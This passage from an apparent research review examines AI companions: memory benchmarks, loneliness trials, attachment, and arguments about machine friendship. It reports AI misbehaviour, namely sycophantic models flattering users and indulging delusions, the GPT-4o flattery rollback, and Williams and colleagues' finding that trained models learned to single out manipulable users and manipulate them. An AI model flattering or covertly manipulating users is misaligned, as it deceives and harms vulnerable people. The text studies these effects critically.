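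A missing action doesn't always make a response bad, and there is only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgment of whether a response was adequate. *K-Bench* (2026) is more favourable to the best models, which held supportive and clinically coherent conversations with simulated patients, while weaker ones repeatedly failed to explore the risk. Both benchmarks use a professional standard that many devoted friends would not meet. But leaving out the name of a service matters more for an AI companion, which can only offer words, than for a friend, who can drive to Ruth's house if they don't know what to say.

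**Knowing someone for years.** An old friend would remember that the soup was Daniel's mother's recipe and that Ruth makes it on his birthday. They might remember that she said something similar last autumn, after her dog died, and felt better once her sister came to stay. The right reply to her last remark depends partly on this history, and might be to ask about her sister as well as about suicide.

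In a random sample of messages, Behnam and colleagues found that only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current exchange. At that rate, someone who sends 30 messages a day would send about one such message a day. When a message referred back to an earlier one, the median distance between them was 2,157 messages. A developer who looked only at the average could think the problem was nearly solved, because searching the most recent messages found what was needed 95.9% of the time overall. When what was needed was far back, the search found it only 2.2% of the time.

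A system can have a record of past conversations and still fail to use it in a natural reply. One of Luke's users wrote that she would relax with the music Luke had recommended, and the system replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind. When asked directly, the same model with the same record could name the artists. Across 72 such moments, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about the past correctly, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. Counting every fact is a harsh standard, since a friend wouldn't list every artist either. When it only had to show some memory of the subject, the model succeeded 22.2% of the time with the full record. Sumida and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did much better, at 53.4% with only the summary, but a fuller record did not consistently help it either. Users gave higher ratings to sessions in which the system picked up their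 reference, but this comes from only 48 sessions and may have other causes.

Bringing up the past more often is not the answer, since doing so at the wrong moment seemed to lower ratings. When Luke greeted one user with a question about their "little superhero", the user replied that they had just had a serious fight with their wife. Behnam and colleagues also found that models mentioned the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the same earlier messages were labeled "memories", even when nothing from the past was relevant. Both studies lasted about four months, so how a system would do after several years is unknown.

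Long acquaintance may also make people harder to fool. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used more than ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build imitations of that person with a small language model. Five strangers often preferred an imitation to the volunteer's real reply, but seven friends of at least three years picked the real one most often. Newer systems may come closer to fooling friends. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chat with him and an imitation of him at the same time, and 13 identified him correctly. Random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the judges may have been guessing. But to keep the game interesting, the rules discouraged questions that would have exposed the imitation immediately, such as what the judge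 had given him for his last birthday. The test therefore left out much of what friends know about each other.

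## What companion systems do for their users, and what critics say they lack

A companion system might do its user some good even if an old friend would see through it in a minute. Researchers have mostly tested this by measuring loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less company than one wants.

### Effects on loneliness

The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that Harvard Business School helped to fund. In one experiment, paid online workers rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on one activity. Some talked to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3 and was instructed to act as a talkative companion called Jessie. The researchers told some participants that Jessie was a person, and kept only the 37% of that group who believed it.

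| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Chatting with the AI and chatting with a person each lowered loneliness by about seven points. But the person was a stranger, another paid worker, so the experiment suggests that a 2023 chatbot could reduce loneliness as much as a short chat with a stranger, which is a much lower standard than matching a friend.

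De Freitas and colleagues had one group of about 400 people chat with an AI companion every day for a week, while a similar group only answered questions. The chatting group was less lonely than the other group on four of the seven days. But 23% of the chatting group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others, and people who disliked the chatbot were presumably the most likely to leave. Another experiment suggested that the chatbot reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, which mattered more than how competently it handled the conversation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, an ordinary AI assistant reduced loneliness only slightly.

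Feeling heard also depends on who people think is listening. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies written by people, but that the effect shrank when recipients learned an AI had written them. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who all received replies written by AI. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a human. Better training could not close this gap, because the replies labelled as AI were already as good as those labelled as human.

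### Trials lasting weeks or months

Longer studies have been less encouraging. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the eleven researchers were at MIT and four were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused either change.

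In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether it took place in text or in one of two voices. One version of the analysis found small advantages for voice, which faded with heavy use. Another abstract of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

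In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to AIs that differed in friendliness. Kirk and several co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's behavior with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers applied to its internal activity. Adding the vector made the model joke, confide in the user and claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

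In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Even so, users of the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to have AI companions in future. Four weeks with a friendly version made no measurable difference to their loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being. Letting the model see earlier conversations did not affect health either. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

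*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with Replika, a popular companion app, with three weeks of word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with people. The word games were more habit-forming.

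In an experiment described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students at the start of university spent two weeks either texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and improved students' moods more than the journal did, but did not reduce their loneliness. Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved just after a chat without any lasting benefit, so the 15-minute result of De Freitas and colleagues may be real but add up to little over a month.

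Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known by someone. That may be right, but a randomly chosen student also knows little about their partner after two weeks. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC study, suggests instead that students benefited from giving support as well as receiving it. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, cautions that students have many other chances to meet people, so companions might still help isolated older people like Ruth.

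The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively tended to continue, and continued heavy use went with lower well-being, mostly because heavy users spent less time with other people. The link was small, as use one standard deviation above average at the start predicted well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route. The study measured continued use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends.

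### Alleged and proposed harms

Even if average effects are small, a few people can be seriously harmed. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. A trial could establish what happened to particular users but would not show how common such cases are.

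Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list 18 traits that might cause harm and discuss four in detail:

- The relationship has no natural end, so a user may feel guilty about stopping.
- The company can withdraw the product.
- The companion acts anxiously attached, for example by seeming hurt when the user leaves.
- The companion makes the user feel protective towards it.

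One Replika user worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to her. Knox and colleagues suggest learning from Tamagotchis, the toy pets of the 1990s. Some died of neglect, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues' list consists of hypotheses, drawn partly from science fiction, and they say that most still need testing.

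Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, criticize the business model of AI companions. Users want to be less lonely, but a company earns more if they stay and become attached, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke also cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that more than 90% sold user data to other companies. Their argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how far companies act on it. It also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, because their makers have different incentives. Yet a third of the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 68% of these had used general-purpose AI, while only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

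### Which failures are failures of learning

One way to sort these failures is to ask which of them would remain if the developer had a perfect learning method.

| Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Not using what the user said months ago | Limit of learning |
| Missing a veiled hint of suicide | Limit of learning |
| Recognising a crisis but not naming a service that could help | Partly the choice of reward, since developers could reward it |
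| Flattering the user or going along with a delusion | Mostly the choice of reward |
| Encouraging attachment that brings no benefit | Choice of reward |
| Withdrawing a companion, or selling its users' secrets | Neither: a business decision |
| Comforting people less because they know it is an AI | Neither: a fact about people |

The best evidence on attachment is the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which used one model throughout. Participants found the friendly and cold versions equally helpful but became more attached to the friendly ones, so the attachment came from a disposition that a developer can turn up or down. Attachment was greatest at a moderate setting, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that setting.

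Training a companion on people's approval can make it flatter users, even if nobody wants it to. Developers often show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Suppose Ruth complains about her sister, and the companion can either agree that the sister is selfish or suggest that Ruth hear her sister's side. If 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees, the training will tend to favor agreement.

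Training can turn this slight majority preference into a strong habit. A common method rewards high scores and penalizes straying too far from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of one-tenth, the best strategy under this rule multiplies the original odds of agreeing by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. A model that used to agree one time in ten would then agree about 86% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

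In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

A better learner would not solve this problem and might make it worse. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. In their 2026 position paper *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant want developers to judge companions by how much their users engage with other people. But contact with other people takes months to change and depends on many things, so it is much harder to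 train on than a rating at the end of a chat.

### Whether a program can be a friend

Some critics would deny that Ruth's companion was her friend even if it remembered everything, noticed every hint and never flattered her. Like Searle in his Chinese Room argument, they can grant that the system performs perfectly.

Critics most often deny that a companion program can be a friend because it feels nothing for its user. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reply that friends do not need feelings. They imagine that Charlie has lost a loved one, and that Shelly feels so much for Charlie that she is too distraught to help, while Sam feels less and turns up. They also mention depersonalisation disorder, which can leave people knowing that they love their families without feeling it. Few of us would say that these people cannot be friends. On their view, feelings matter because they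 usually lead to caring behaviour, and friendship requires only that each side wishes the other well and that their dealings are mostly rewarding for both. Weijers and Munn conclude that many Replika users already have a friend in their companion.

The examples show that strong feelings are unnecessary, but Sam and the people with the disorder still want things for others, and it is much less clear that a program does. Weijers and Munn treat a built-in goal of benefiting the user as equivalent to a wish, and good ratings as the program's share of the rewards. Their account also excludes a con artist who provides months of pleasant company to rob someone. A companion trained to maximise time in the app would resemble the con artist more than Sam. So even on the most generous account, whether a companion is a friend depends partly on what its developer chose to reward.

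Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, ask instead whether Ruth could be a friend to the companion. Their argument has four steps:

1. Being a friend means caring about the other's good for the other's own sake.
2. This makes sense only if the other has a good of its own.
3. An AI companion has no good of its own, because it is a tool, and what is good for a tool depends on what people want it for.
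4. So nobody who understands what an AI companion is can be its friend.

Lott and Hasselberger compare a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because people want the car to run, whereas poison is bad for a camel whatever anyone wants from it. A user might answer that they care about the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger reply that people design the character for a purpose too. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it, and argue that it would need repair if it began to describe itself as happy.

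The third step is the weakest. Something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own, as dogs bred for company do. Lott and Hasselberger answer that a dog is a living being and not a mere tool. Their argument therefore rests mostly on the dog being alive, and they admit that they have no full account of what else might have a good of its own, such as a society. Many philosophers would say that what matters is the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. If so, the question is whether an AI system has experiences, which a conversation test cannot settle. In either case, the argument does not depend on any limit of machine learning. It would apply to a perfectly trained companion unless the training had also given it interests of its own.

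In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts*, Symons and Sanwoolu make one argument that does depend on how AI systems learn. They say people can weigh loyalty to a friend against fairness to a stranger, whereas an AI system must reduce every value to the single number it optimizes. This is unconvincing because a single number can reflect many values, and a reward can favor replies that weigh loyalty against fairness. Their other argument is better and doesn't depend on learning. A friend who spends an evening with Ruth gives up the chance to spend it with someone else, while a program that talks to thousands of people at once gives up nothing. O'Driscoll and Dechant similarly hold that only something that can die can care.

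In *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, Guest and van Rooij deny that relationships between people and machines could be equivalent to friendship, romance or therapy between people. Their wider case includes the Ingenia Theorem, in which Guerzhoy found a gap. According to Radboud University's press release, they also hold that AI systems are not minds. That could be true even if the theorem proves nothing about companions, but it needs a separate argument. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* makes a similar claim by calling conversations with a program "one-on-none".

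These arguments are about what friendship is, but Lott and Hasselberger also conclude that a tool can do only so much for loneliness, because people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved. Li explains the student experiment in a similar way, but in terms of the *feeling* of giving support, which a program might be able to produce. Some Replika users already check how their companion is feeling and try to cheer it up. A developer could therefore try to reduce loneliness by building a companion that seemed to need looking after, a trait that Knox and colleagues list as harmful.
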